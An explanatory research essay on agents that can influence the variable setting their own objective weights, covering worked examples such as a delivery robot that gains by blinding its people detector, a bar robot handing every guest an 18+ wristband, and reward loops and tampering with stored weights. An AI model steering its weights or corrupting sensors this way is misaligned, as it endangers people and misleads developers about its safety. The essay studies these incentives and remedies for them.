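# Incentives for an agent to influence the state variables that set its own objective weights

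## How a state variable comes to set the weights between objectives

An agent with several objectives needs a way to trade them off against each other. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly without hitting anyone, and a chatbot should help its user but not help with a crime. The most common method gives each objective a number, called its objective weight, and scores the agent on the weighted sum. In many designs the weights are fixed, but in others they depend on a state variable that can change, such as the tilt of a robot, the reading of a detector, a setting in memory or the text of a conversation. If the agent can influence that variable, it can score well either by doing its task better or by bringing about conditions in which the things it does badly count for less. The second route is open to simple control systems as well as to language models, because it follows from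 how the score is calculated.

### Rewards and weighted sums

Most of the relevant work is in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state, such as the position and speed of a car and of everything near it. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so an action that brings no reward now can be the best choice if it leads to states with larger rewards.

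An agent with several objectives receives a separate reward for each one at every step. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to save time and fuel while staying safe. A weighted sum combines the rewards into one. Suppose a fast road scores 10 for progress and −5 for safety, and a slow road scores 4 and 0. With a weight of 0.8 on progress and 0.2 on safety, the fast road earns 7 and the slow one 3.2, so the car should take the fast road. If the weights are swapped, the fast road earns −2 and the slow one 0.8, so the car should take the slow road. As Abels and colleagues point out, if the designer knows the weights in advance and never changes them, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward.

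*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that some compromises between objectives are not optimal under any set of fixed weights. A more practical problem with fixed weights is that the right trade-off depends on circumstances. The same paper gives the example of animals, which need to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days, so nobody can predict what an animal will do without knowing its state. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI models that read both text and images. With one fixed balance between safety and helpfulness, a model refuses harmless requests and also complies with an innocent-looking question about a dangerous picture.

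The remedy is a weight rule, a function w(z) that turns the value of some variable z, the weight variable, into objective weights.

### A robot whose weights depend on its tilt

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, built a clear physical example. Their robot stands on two wheels and falls over unless it keeps correcting itself. It also has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Both jobs use the same two motors, so a burst of speed towards the target can cost the robot its balance. The reward at each step is

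reward = β(s) × balance + (1 − β(s)) × navigation + safety

where s is the current state and β(s) lies between 0 and 1. The balance term starts from 1 and loses points for tilt, for rapid tilting and for spinning. The navigation term pays for getting closer to the target, facing it and reaching it, and subtracts for collisions, for passing close to obstacles and for jerky control. The safety term, which penalizes excessive speed and, in risky states, hard acceleration, stands outside the weighting and always counts in full.

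The tilt angle θ sets β, the weight on balance, which equals 2|θ|/π up to a maximum of 1. When the robot is upright, β = 0 and only navigation counts. At 45 degrees, balance and navigation count equally, and when the robot is lying flat, β = 1 and only balance counts.

Huang and colleagues support the design with measurements taken during training. For each objective, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the policy to improve that objective alone. The two gradients pointed against each other in 30.4% of updates. In the third of updates with the least tilt, the balance gradient was on average about 36 times as large as the navigation gradient, compared with 1.2 and 1.3 times in the other two thirds. A single coefficient rescales the gradients by the same factors whatever the tilt, so it cannot even out a ratio that changes with tilt.

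They then tested the policy in simulation, on one fixed obstacle map and on randomly generated maps with many obstacles. PPO and DDPG are standard training algorithms.

| Configuration | Success, fixed map | Success, hardest maps |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt rule β(s), trained with PPO | 98% | 95% |
| Tilt rule β(s), trained with DDPG | 92% | 70% |
| Policy outputs the weight, adjusted for the current state | 57% | 74% |
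| Policy outputs the weight directly | none (time ran out) | none (time ran out) |
| One weight for all states, adjusted between episodes | none (time ran out) | none (time ran out) |
| The same, without the speed and acceleration penalties | 50% | 25% |
| Fixed blend of a balancing and a navigating policy | 39% | none (time ran out) |
| High-level policy commanding a motor controller | 72% | 2% |
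| Balance training first, navigation second | none (fell) | none (fell) |

The tilt rule clearly performs best in the table, but no run uses a constant β in the reward, which would test the rule directly against fixed weights. In one of the two closest rows, a single coefficient applies to every state and stays fixed within an episode but changes between episodes. In the other, the coefficient is constant but mixes the actions of two separate policies instead of weighting the reward. Once the robot was trained, its steepest tilt in an average test episode was 0.14 radians (about 8 degrees), at which the rule would set β to roughly 0.09. A trained robot therefore spends nearly all its time with more than nine tenths of the weight on navigation. The published runs don't show whether the rule did better because β varied, perhaps early in training when the robot often falls, or whether a small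 constant β would have done nearly as well.

In the row where the policy outputs its own weight directly, the agent had complete control over its weights but made almost no progress towards the target. Its failed runs ended, on average, with 99% or more of the distance remaining. Huang and colleagues conclude that unstructured adjustment is insufficient. The policy may have learned to favour whichever reward was easier to earn, but they did not examine this, so the result is only compatible with that explanation.

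The coefficient β is used only during training. On the physical robot, which succeeded in 95% of trials, the policy maps sensor readings directly to wheel torques without computing β. Any habit that the weight rule encouraged during training would remain in the policy.

### Three sources of weights

The robot's weights are a direct function of tilt, which is a physical quantity. To change the weights, the robot has to change the physical world, here by turning its wheels.

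Weights can also come from a stored setting that some procedure updates. For example, a warehouse robot might keep a caution level in memory that rises by one step whenever it logs a near miss. Its weights depend on the recorded level, so it can influence them by having fewer near misses, failing to log them or overwriting the number. The closest real case is in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where the training procedure updated a single adjustable coefficient according to recent progress in navigation. That robot's behaviour affected the coefficient only for later episodes, so a policy that maximizes the return of one episode gains nothing from the change.

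A third kind of design estimates the weights from evidence. The designers believe that some facts determine the right balance, such as whether a child is in the room or what the user cares about, and the system infers these facts from what it observes. An agent can then shift its weights without changing the facts, by affecting which evidence the estimator receives. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Meta-Aligner*. They train a language model together with a small network that reads each prompt and outputs weights for objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The small network learns partly from the language model's own output. Fixed reward models score each response, and a formula converts the scores into target weights, giving more weight to whichever objective scored higher. A model that is already funny therefore generates evidence that humour should count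 for more. This feedback loop is mild because Xu and colleagues train the language model to imitate its best-scoring responses and leave full reinforcement learning for future work.

### Reward models that read the prompt

Most of the recent examples involve language models. Developers commonly train these against a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human judges. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that rates each response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and the readability of code. A gating layer reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights that sum to one. Wang and colleagues call fixed weights "too rigid" because safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, but hardly matters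 when the prompt asks for help with a maths problem.

The gating layer learns this weight rule from pairs of responses with a recorded preference, and the result can look odd. In the model card *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues show the largest coefficients for a request for synonyms of "beautiful", after a correction for the reward model's bias toward long answers. The largest, 0.199, is for code complexity. Anyone can work out from the tilt rule which states give balance a large weight, but with a learned gate one has to try prompts to find out.

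*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares fixed and varying weights, a comparison that is missing for the robot. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with four equal weights and with weights inferred from each prompt. Inferring the weights raised the win rate against a reference model from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may reflect a poor baseline, since a model that had only imitated example answers scored 48.5%, above the version with equal weights. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss from fixed weights, which grows with the spread of ideal weights across prompts. For inferred weights, the theorem again gives only a lower bound, which shrinks with more training data. The experiments are stronger evidence for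 inferring the weights than the theorem is, because a low lower bound does not guarantee a low loss.

Some designs jump between regimes, which are ranges of the weight variable within which the weights stay the same or nearly so. In one set of training runs in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), an AI judge scores responses to safety prompts for both safety and helpfulness, but scores responses to general tasks only for task performance. The weight on safety is therefore zero for general tasks. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) bases the switch on the response. It applies one set of reward weights if the response passes both a safety threshold and a task threshold, and a second set, with a cap of 0.6, if it does not. By design, the agent's own action selects the weights.

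The agent's influence is easier to overlook when the gate reads the prompt, because a model that answers a single question cannot change the question and so cannot change its weights. But Wang and colleagues define the prompt to include the earlier turns of the conversation, and in a long conversation the model wrote many of those turns. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, describe a sales and customer-service system at ByteDance whose input at every turn contains all its previous replies. (Their reward weights vary too, but the training procedure sets them from gradient sizes, not from the conversation.) If a gating layer read such a history, the third reply would help to set the weights used to score the fourth. This does not affect the third reply's own reward if training scores every reply separately, but if training adds up reward over the whole conversation,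 the model can get more reward by steering the conversation towards subjects where the gate puts little weight on safety.

### When the weights come from outside

Much research on changing weights avoids this difficulty because the agent cannot influence what changes them. In the test environment of Abels and colleagues, an agent drives a mine cart, digs up ores and sells them, and the weights are the prices of the ores and the cost of fuel. Prices fluctuate regardless of how the cart moves, and the agent has to adapt quickly. In the standard version, the possible weights divide into seven regions, each with its own best policy. Recent work keeps the same arrangement. The truck-driving policy in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) takes a weight vector as an input, and the language model in *Which Preferences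 to Train On?* (2026) learns to follow a preference given explicitly in the prompt. Other methods, such as those in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) and *SAW* (2026), let the training procedure adjust the weights during learning.

With two objectives, each step adds w(z) × safety + (1 − w(z)) × task to the return. When z is an ore price, the agent's actions can change the return only through the safety and task rewards, so a higher return means better performance under the weights then in force. When z is a tilt angle, a logged near miss or the last ten turns of a conversation, actions also change w(z). Training reinforces whatever actions preceded a high return, whether they improved performance or shifted the weights in the agent's favor. Weight steering is influencing z because of its effect on one's own weights. It becomes possible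 as soon as actions affect z, because the agent can then optimize the weights, which the designer meant as a fixed standard for each situation.

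## What an agent gains by changing its own weights

Whether weight steering pays depends on how much reward a change of weights brings and on what the change costs. With two objectives, the gain takes one line to derive. Let S be the safety reward in a given step, T the task reward and w(z) the weight on safety:

reward = w(z)S + (1 − w(z))T

If the agent moves z slightly while S and T stay the same, the reward changes at the rate

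w′(z)(S − T)

where w′(z) is the slope of the weight rule, the amount by which the safety weight rises per unit of z. When safety scores better than the task, S − T is positive, and the agent gains by pushing z in the direction that raises the safety weight. When the task scores better, it gains by pushing z the other way. In both cases the agent gains by moving weight onto the objective that already scores better. A rule that jumps between regimes has no slope at the jump, but there the gain is simply the change in weight multiplied by S − T.

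Moving z usually changes S and T as well, so the full derivative has two more terms:

w′(z)(S − T) + w(z)S′ + (1 − w(z))T′

Here S′ and T′ are the rates at which the two rewards change with z. Only the first term is an incentive for weight steering. The second and third terms measure how performance changes under the current weights, and the designer wants the agent to respond to them.

In some designs, the task term T always has full weight and the safety term S is a penalty that is never above zero, so the reward is T + w(z)S. The steering term is then w′(z)S, and for a given behaviour, lowering the safety weight never reduces the agent's reward.

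Weight rules usually exist to protect whichever objective is at risk. The tilt rule, for example, raises the weight on balance when the robot tilts. But an objective at risk tends to score badly, so a protective rule tends to shift weight onto a low-scoring objective, and the agent gets more reward if it can prevent the shift.

### A delivery robot and its detector

Suppose a delivery robot works among people. In each step it can work fast, which gives T = 10 and S = −5, or slowly, which gives T = 4 and S = 0. The safety weight is 0.8 when a detector reports people nearby and 0.1 when it reports nobody.

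| Behaviour near people | Reward if the detector reports people | Reward if it reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | −2 | 8.5 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 3.6 |

When the detector reports people, the robot does best by working slowly and earns 0.8 per step. When it reports nobody, the robot does best by working fast and earns 8.5 per step. The difference is 7.7 per step, even though the same people are standing in the same places in both cases.

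Part of the gap comes from the change in weight alone. If the robot keeps working slowly while its safety weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its reward rises from 0.8 to 3.6. This gain of 2.8 is the change in weight, −0.7, multiplied by S − T, which is −4. The other 4.9 comes from switching to fast work, which earns more reward than slow work at the lower weight. The derivative holds behaviour fixed, so it understates how much an agent that can adapt its behaviour gains from a large change in weight.

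Now suppose the robot can permanently blind the detector, so that it always reports that nobody is nearby, but loses 20 reward once for doing so. The higher reward adds 15.4 over two steps and 23.1 over three, so blinding yields a net gain from the third step. If the task has no end and the robot discounts later rewards by γ, the extra reward is worth 7.7/(1 − γ), which exceeds 20 when γ is above about 0.615. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 77. If people are nearby only a quarter of the time, the average gain falls to about 1.9 per step, and blinding yields a net gain from the eleventh step instead of the third.

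Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They study AI systems that can change a user's preferences. One objective they analyse scores each step by the user's preferences at that step, as w(z) does here. Their theorem covers problems with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the system cannot undo. If the best average reward after the change exceeds the best average reward without it by any fixed margin, every optimal policy makes the change when the planning horizon is long enough. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the margin accumulates at every step. The delivery robot meets this condition, since its best average reward is 8.5 after the change and 0.8 without it.

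A short horizon is only a partial defence. A robot that planned two steps ahead would leave the detector alone if blinding it had a cost of 20, but would still blind it at a cost of 5, because the gain would exceed that cost within a single step. Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which a short horizon causes the harmful influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but erodes trust later, so a recommender system chooses it when considering only the next step, but not when planning further ahead.

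The designer chose a weight of 0.8 for when people are nearby, and at that weight fast work earns −2 per step. Over ten steps, a robot that blinds the detector and works fast has a recorded return of 65 after the deduction for blinding it, compared with 8 for a robot that works slowly and leaves the detector alone. At the intended weight, the first robot's work is worth −20, but a developer who tracked only the recorded return would see a large improvement.

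### Why extreme weights are attractive

With a safety weight of w, the robot's reward is 10 − 15w for fast work and 4 − 4w for slow work. The best achievable reward at each weight is the higher of the two. The two rewards are equal at w = 6/11, or about 0.55, so the robot should work fast below that weight and slowly above it.

A maximum of straight lines is always convex, meaning that a line segment between two points on the curve never passes below it. The same holds for tasks with many steps and many possible policies. The value of each policy is a linear function of the weights, so the maximum over all policies is piecewise linear and convex, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for the optimal value from any starting state when the weights stay fixed during the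 task.

The slope of the curve at each weight equals S − T for the best behaviour at that weight, which is −4 where slow work is best and −15 where fast work is best. Lowering the safety weight by 0.1 therefore gains the robot 0.4 at a high weight and 1.5 at a low one. Once the weight is low enough for the robot to work fast, the robot gains almost four times as much from the same reduction.

Convexity also gives the agent a reason to change its weights when it cannot change their average. Suppose the weight is 0.45, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, perhaps because the detector cannot tell whether anyone is there. The robot's best reward is 3.25, from fast work. If a coin toss then sets the weight to 0.1 or 0.8, the robot can adapt its behaviour to the result and earns 8.5 or 0.8, an average of 4.65. The toss raises the expected reward by 1.4 per step, although the expected weight is still 0.45.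 The gain disappears if the same behaviour is best at every weight involved. For example, a toss between 0.1 and 0.5 gives the same expected reward as a fixed weight of 0.3, because the robot works fast at all three weights.

The post *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot with this incentive. A switch determines whether the robot should tidy or cook, and in an hour a person will arrive and set it, with equal chances of either choice. If the robot sets the switch at random straight away, the chances remain equal and the robot gains an hour of useful work. According to the post, the gap between the curve and the straight line measures two incentives together, one to learn the right objective and one to randomize it. In the delivery example, looking around the room properly and tossing a coin are each worth 1.4 per step to the robot, although only looking around protects people.

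### Constants that stop being harmless

In the example, a robot that works slowly is perfectly safe, yet it still gains 2.8 per step when safety counts for less. It gains because perfect safety scores 0 and slow work scores 4, so shifting weight from safety to work raises its total score. The designer could just as well have scored perfect safety as 4, which would remove the gain, or as 40, which would turn it into a loss.

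This choice makes no difference under fixed weights in a task of fixed length. If the designer adds a constant k to S in every step, each policy's reward rises by wk per step, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can end the task early or prolong it, constants matter even under fixed weights, because a positive constant rewards the agent for continuing. When the weight depends on the detector, the constant adds 0.8k if the detector reports people and 0.1k if it reports nobody, so the gap between the two regimes becomes 7.7 − 0.7k.

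At k = 4, a robot that stays slow no longer gains from a lower weight, but a gap of 4.9 remains because the robot can speed up. At k = 11, the gap is zero and the robot earns 9.6 in either regime. Above 11, the incentive reverses. At k = 20, the robot earns 16.8 per step when the detector reports people and 10.5 when it reports nobody, so a bonus intended to encourage safe behaviour around people gives it a reason to make the detector report people all the time or to spend its time in crowds.

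Adding the same constant to both S and T changes nothing, because the weights sum to one. The agent's incentive depends on where the zero of one scale lies relative to the zero of the other. Designers who are used to fixed weights have no reason to check this, and some rewards have no natural zero. For example, if developers train a reward model only on which of two responses people prefer, the data determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies.

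Setting k = 11 is a crude way to make the agent indifferent between two regimes, and it works only for those two. At the intermediate weight of 0.45, the robot would get 8.2, which is 1.4 less than at either extreme. The gap is still 1.4 because a constant tilts the whole curve without making it less convex.

### Switching back and forth

The robot can gain even more by changing its weights repeatedly than by changing them once. Suppose it earns reward for moving towards its destination and loses as much for moving away, so going back and forth should earn nothing. If a unit of progress is worth 3 in one regime and 1 in another, the robot can advance a unit in the first regime, switch, retreat a unit in the second and switch back. It earns 3, loses 1 and ends where it started with a net reward of 2. As long as the two switches together use up less than 2 units of reward, the robot can earn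 more by repeating the loop indefinitely than by arriving.

An agent can gain by switching objectives even without a loop. *Reward function learning: the value function* gives the example of a household robot with two pizzas to cook and one patch of mud to wash away. The pizzas are together worth 1 point under the cooking objective, the mud is worth 0.5 under the washing objective, and the robot loses 0.05 for each turn before it switches off. Two levers select the objective, and until the robot touches one, each objective has a weight of one half. A robot that ignores the levers and does both jobs scores 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.6. If each step is scored under the objective in force at the time, the robot does better to walk to the cooking lever, cook, walk to the washing lever and then wash. This takes nine penalized turns instead of three, but the robot scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05 for the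 same cooking and cleaning.

Loops are an old problem in reinforcement learning, with or without variable weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a simulated cyclist that earns a bonus for staying balanced and may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. The standard remedy comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traces some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form.

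### What potential functions remove

The form requires a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, this is simply the rise in potential, so any route that returns to its starting state earns a total bonus of zero. With discounting, the intermediate terms still cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the resulting return after T steps:

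return with bonus = original return + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state)

The agent cannot affect its initial state, and in an endless task the final term shrinks to zero if Φ is bounded. The bonus therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment or the original reward.

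In the example with rewards of 3 and 1, progress alone has this form, because the robot gains as much by advancing as it loses by retreating. Multiplying the change in progress by a variable weight destroys the form. The designer can restore it by defining the potential Φ as the current weight times the progress so far. Ignoring discounting, the robot then receives 3 for advancing one unit in the first regime. It loses 2 when it switches to the second regime, because the unit already gained falls in value from 3 to 1. It loses 1 by retreating and nothing by switching back with no progress, so the rewards around the loop sum to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still give positive reward, as the first one does here, but no policy can raise its return by going round the loop.

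This remedy has two limits. The first is that a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy even when that policy is bad. Suppose the designer tries to deter the delivery robot from blinding its detector by giving every state with a blinded detector a potential of −100 and every other state a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot loses 90 when it blinds the detector. In every later step it receives 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. The discounted value of these later rewards is exactly 90, which cancels the initial loss, so the robot gains as much from blinding the detector as it did before.

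The other limit is that if the task stops after a fixed number of steps, the final term does not vanish, and its value depends on where the agent finishes. Suppose the robot has made 10 units of progress when the task stops. With the weight inside the potential, that progress counts for 30 in the first regime and 10 in the second. The robot can no longer gain from loops, but it would give up as much as 20 in other reward to finish in the first regime. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) identifies this term as the one that breaks the guarantee, because the agent can influence its final state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the usual solution, setting the potential of every final state to zero.

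Setting the final potential to zero removes the reward for ending in a favourable regime, but here it also removes the reward for arriving. The total bonus becomes −Φ(initial state) for every policy, whether the robot delivers its parcel or never moves. This is fine if the bonus is only meant to speed up learning, because the task supplies a separate reward. But if that separate reward is a weighted sum with weight w(z), the agent still has the original incentive to steer the weights.

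### Rewards for reducing a need

In some models the change in potential is the whole reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) model animals that must keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. They define drive as how far the body's state is from its set point, and the reward for an action as the amount by which it reduces drive.

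The animal's weights vary with its state in this model, since food is worth more to a hungry animal, but the animal gains nothing by starving itself before a meal. If drive is the square of the food deficit, eating one unit is worth 7 at a deficit of 4 (16 − 9) and only 1 at a deficit of 1. But an animal that lets its deficit grow from 1 to 4 loses 15, exactly what it gains by eating until the deficit is 1 again. When variable weights all derive from one potential function, an agent cannot gain by leaving a state and returning to it.

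Without discounting, the total reward in this model depends only on the first and last states. Keramati and Gutkin compare it to walking over hills between two fixed points, where the net change in height is the same on every route. An animal could come close to death without losing any total reward, provided it recovered. They prove that with discounting, maximizing total reward is equivalent to minimizing the discounted sum of deviations from the set point, so the animal does best to reach the set point quickly and stay there.

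This result gives an agent that can influence its weights an unwelcome incentive to lower them. Suppose a robot's drive is its safety weight times its shortfall in safety. With a shortfall of 5 and a weight of 0.8, the drive is 4. If the robot lowers the weight to 0.1, the drive falls to 0.5 and the robot receives a reward of 3.5, although it is no safer. It cannot collect this reward repeatedly, because raising the weight again loses the same amount. But discounting rewards the robot for lowering the weight early and keeping it low, just as discounting rewards an animal for eating promptly. The animal in the model has no equivalent option, because it cannot alter its set point or the formula for its drive.

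An animal can, however, misjudge what it eats. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals estimate the effect of food from its taste, and they note that their proof holds only if this estimate is unbiased. They suggest that animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their drive. A blinded detector introduces the same kind of error into a robot's reward, but the robot causes this error itself.

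### The two-wheeled robot near upright

The two-wheeled robot is a useful test case because Huang and colleagues published its weight rule and its tilt angles. At tilt θ, its weight on balance is 2|θ|/π, so the slope is 2/π, or about 0.64 per radian of tilt (0.011 per degree). The steering term is this slope multiplied by the difference between the balance and navigation rewards. A robot standing motionless and upright earns the full balance reward of 1, so it can raise its reward by leaning slightly whenever the navigation reward for a step is less than 1.

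The penalty for tilt does little to prevent this near upright. It grows with the square of the angle, and it counts only in proportion to the weight on balance, which is close to zero there. Let N be the navigation reward and c the coefficient of the tilt penalty. If N stays constant and the only penalty is the one on θ², the reward at a steady tilt of θ is

(2θ/π)(1 − cθ²) + (1 − 2θ/π)N

For N below 1, this is largest at θ = √((1 − N)/(3c)), which is greater than zero. With N = 0 and c = 1, the best lean would be 0.58 radians, or 33 degrees.

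The actual robot stayed much closer to upright. Its peak tilt averaged 0.14 radians in simulation, and its mean tilt on hardware was 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. At 0.05 radians the weight on balance is 0.03, so leaning that far would gain the robot at most 0.03 per step if navigation earned nothing. Such a robot also has to lean a little whenever it speeds up or brakes, so tilts of this size are not evidence that it was steering its weights.

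They do not rule it out either. Huang and colleagues do not list the reward coefficients, so the sign of the steering term is unknown. The reward from navigation may exceed 1 in a typical step, in which case standing straighter increases the total reward. Or the incentive to lean may be too weak to matter. A robot on two wheels can hold a lean only by accelerating, which soon triggers the penalty on excessive speed, and rocking back and forth would trigger the penalty on rapid tilting. A large tilt coefficient would also keep the best lean small. With N = 0 and c = 17, for example, it is 0.14 radians.

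The calculation is more informative about the version of the robot whose policy outputs the balance weight directly. That robot can set the weight to 1 without penalty, and doing so increases its reward whenever balance scores higher than navigation. If it stands still, it can collect close to 1 per step until time runs out, whereas reaching the target ends the episode and stops the reward. Unless the reward for arriving is large, it does best to put all the weight on balance and stand still. This fits its failure to make progress, but not its average peak tilt of 0.32 radians on the fixed map, which is more than twice that of the robot with the tilt rule. A policy that had learned to collect the balance reward efficiently should have tilted less.

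One could measure the incentive in both robots by retraining them with a balance reward that starts from 0 instead of 1. Under a constant weight, this change would affect behaviour only through episode length. Under the tilt rule, whenever navigation earns a positive reward, it would also remove the gain from leaning. In the other robot, it would remove the gain from putting all the weight on balance.

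## When staying out of a high-safety regime is wanted and when it defeats the rule

Designers often want an agent to stay out of a high-safety regime. If the two-wheeled robot keeps its weight on balance low by staying upright, the tilt rule is working as intended. A delivery robot that takes an empty side street instead of a crowded pavement also lowers its safety weight and endangers fewer people. A robot that blinds its detector gets the same low weight even with people all around it. Whether the agent's influence defeats the rule depends mainly on how the variable that sets the weight is connected to the risk.

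### Cause, sign and stored setting

A weight variable can be a cause of the risk, a sign of the risk or a stored setting. Tilt is a cause, because a robot that leans further is more likely to fall, and reducing the tilt reduces the risk. A detector reading is a sign. The presence of people produces both the danger and the reading, so the robot can change the reading without changing the danger. The caution level in a warehouse robot's memory is a stored setting. It matches the risk only while the procedure that updates it works properly, and overwriting it does not make the warehouse safer.

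In simulation, the tilt rule can use the robot's true angle. On a physical robot, it would have to use a tilt sensor's reading, which is only a sign of that angle. The robot could then lower the weight its objective gives to balance either by standing up or by disturbing the sensor.

Influence on a cause can be unwelcome. The delivery robot could clear the pavement by driving at people until they left, or it could stop delivering to busy addresses. The detector would correctly show nobody nearby, but no designer would want either result. Influence on a sign or a setting can also be harmless. A robot that wipes dirt off its detector or logs its near misses honestly changes the reading, but it brings the weights closer to the actual risk. The weights stop matching the risk when the agent moves the reading or the setting away from what the facts warrant.

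In the delivery example, taking an empty street and blinding the detector differ in their rewards if the safety reward measures danger correctly. Fast work on an empty street would score 0 for safety instead of −5, so it would earn 2 per step even at the strict weight of 0.8. Slow work among people earns 0.8 per step. The robot therefore has a reason to take the empty street even if its weights never change, but it gains from blinding the detector only because its weights change.

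### The robot that hands out its own wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a case in which the agent produces the sign itself. A robot works at a concert venue in a country where serving alcohol to anyone under 18 is illegal. At the entrance it decides which guests get a wristband marked "18 AND OVER", and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot can give a guest a wristband, refuse one, or check the guest's ID, which always shows whether they are an adult. If the robot has not checked, there is a 1% chance that a human will. If the human finds a mistake, they correct the guest's wristband and the robot receives a penalty.

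The robot has a separate reward for each job. At the door, it loses 1 for every ID check, because checks annoy guests, and 1 for every penalty. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who doesn't. The wristband is therefore a weight variable that sets the weight on serving a drink to 1 or −1.

Under the door reward alone, the robot behaves sensibly. A guest who looks adult has a one-in-three chance of being underage, and a human checks one time in a hundred, so giving a wristband carries an expected penalty of 1/300. The expected penalty is 2/300 for refusing one and 1 for checking the ID. For a guest who looks young, the penalties for giving and refusing are swapped. The robot therefore gives wristbands to guests who look adult and never asks for ID. Under the bar reward alone, a robot standing at the bar serves only guests with wristbands,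 which is also correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke then add the two rewards. The totals below for the first two policies are theirs, and the remaining figures follow from the same assumptions. In each case the robot serves every guest who has a wristband when they reach the bar.

| Policy at the door | Door reward | Bar reward | Total | Underage drinkers, as a share of all guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
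| Wristband if the guest looks adult | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 (about 0.50) | 16.5% |
| Wristband for everyone | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 | 49.5% |
| ID check for everyone | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0% |

The best policy for the combined reward is to give everyone a wristband. For a guest who looks young, this adds 1/300 to the expected penalties and 0.99 to the reward at the bar. Each reward worked alone because the robot could not raise it through its decisions in the other job. The door reward does not depend on drinks, and by the time the robot reaches the bar, the guests already have their wristbands or have been refused them. Once the same robot maximizes the sum, its decisions at the door also determine how much reward it can get at the bar.

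The bar reward gives a good result only for behaviour at the bar. If a robot with the bar reward alone also worked at the door, it too would give everyone a wristband and would earn 199/200. The incentive comes entirely from the bar reward, and the door reward is too small to outweigh it. With the other numbers unchanged, the penalty would have to exceed 249, or humans would have to check more than three quarters of the guests, before the robot stopped giving wristbands to all guests who look young. Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer to leave the penalty unchanged and either change what the bar reward depends on or compensate the robot when one reward replaces the other.

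The robot never changes anyone's age. When guests are assessed honestly, about 67% of those with wristbands are adults. When everyone gets a wristband, the figure is about 50%, the same as in the whole crowd. The wristband then provides no information about age, but the bar reward is still calculated as if it proved that the guest was an adult.

### Conditions under which a rule is meant to hold

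One way to decide which influence is acceptable is to ask what the designers assumed when they wrote the rule. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition of tampering on such assumptions. Designers assume that the reward function will match their intentions under certain conditions, and an agent tampers with the function if it influences it by making one of those conditions fail.

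In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its objective weights are two stored numbers, each 1 or −1. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area times the first weight, plus the number of rocks there times the second. The designers want only diamonds, but the initial weights reward rocks. The user corrects the weights if the agent passes by, and the agent flips them itself if it stands on certain tiles. The conditions are that the agent does not avoid the user and does not step on those tiles. An agent that only maximizes reward tampers with the weights by setting both to 1, then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that visits the user also causes its weights to change, but it breaks neither condition.

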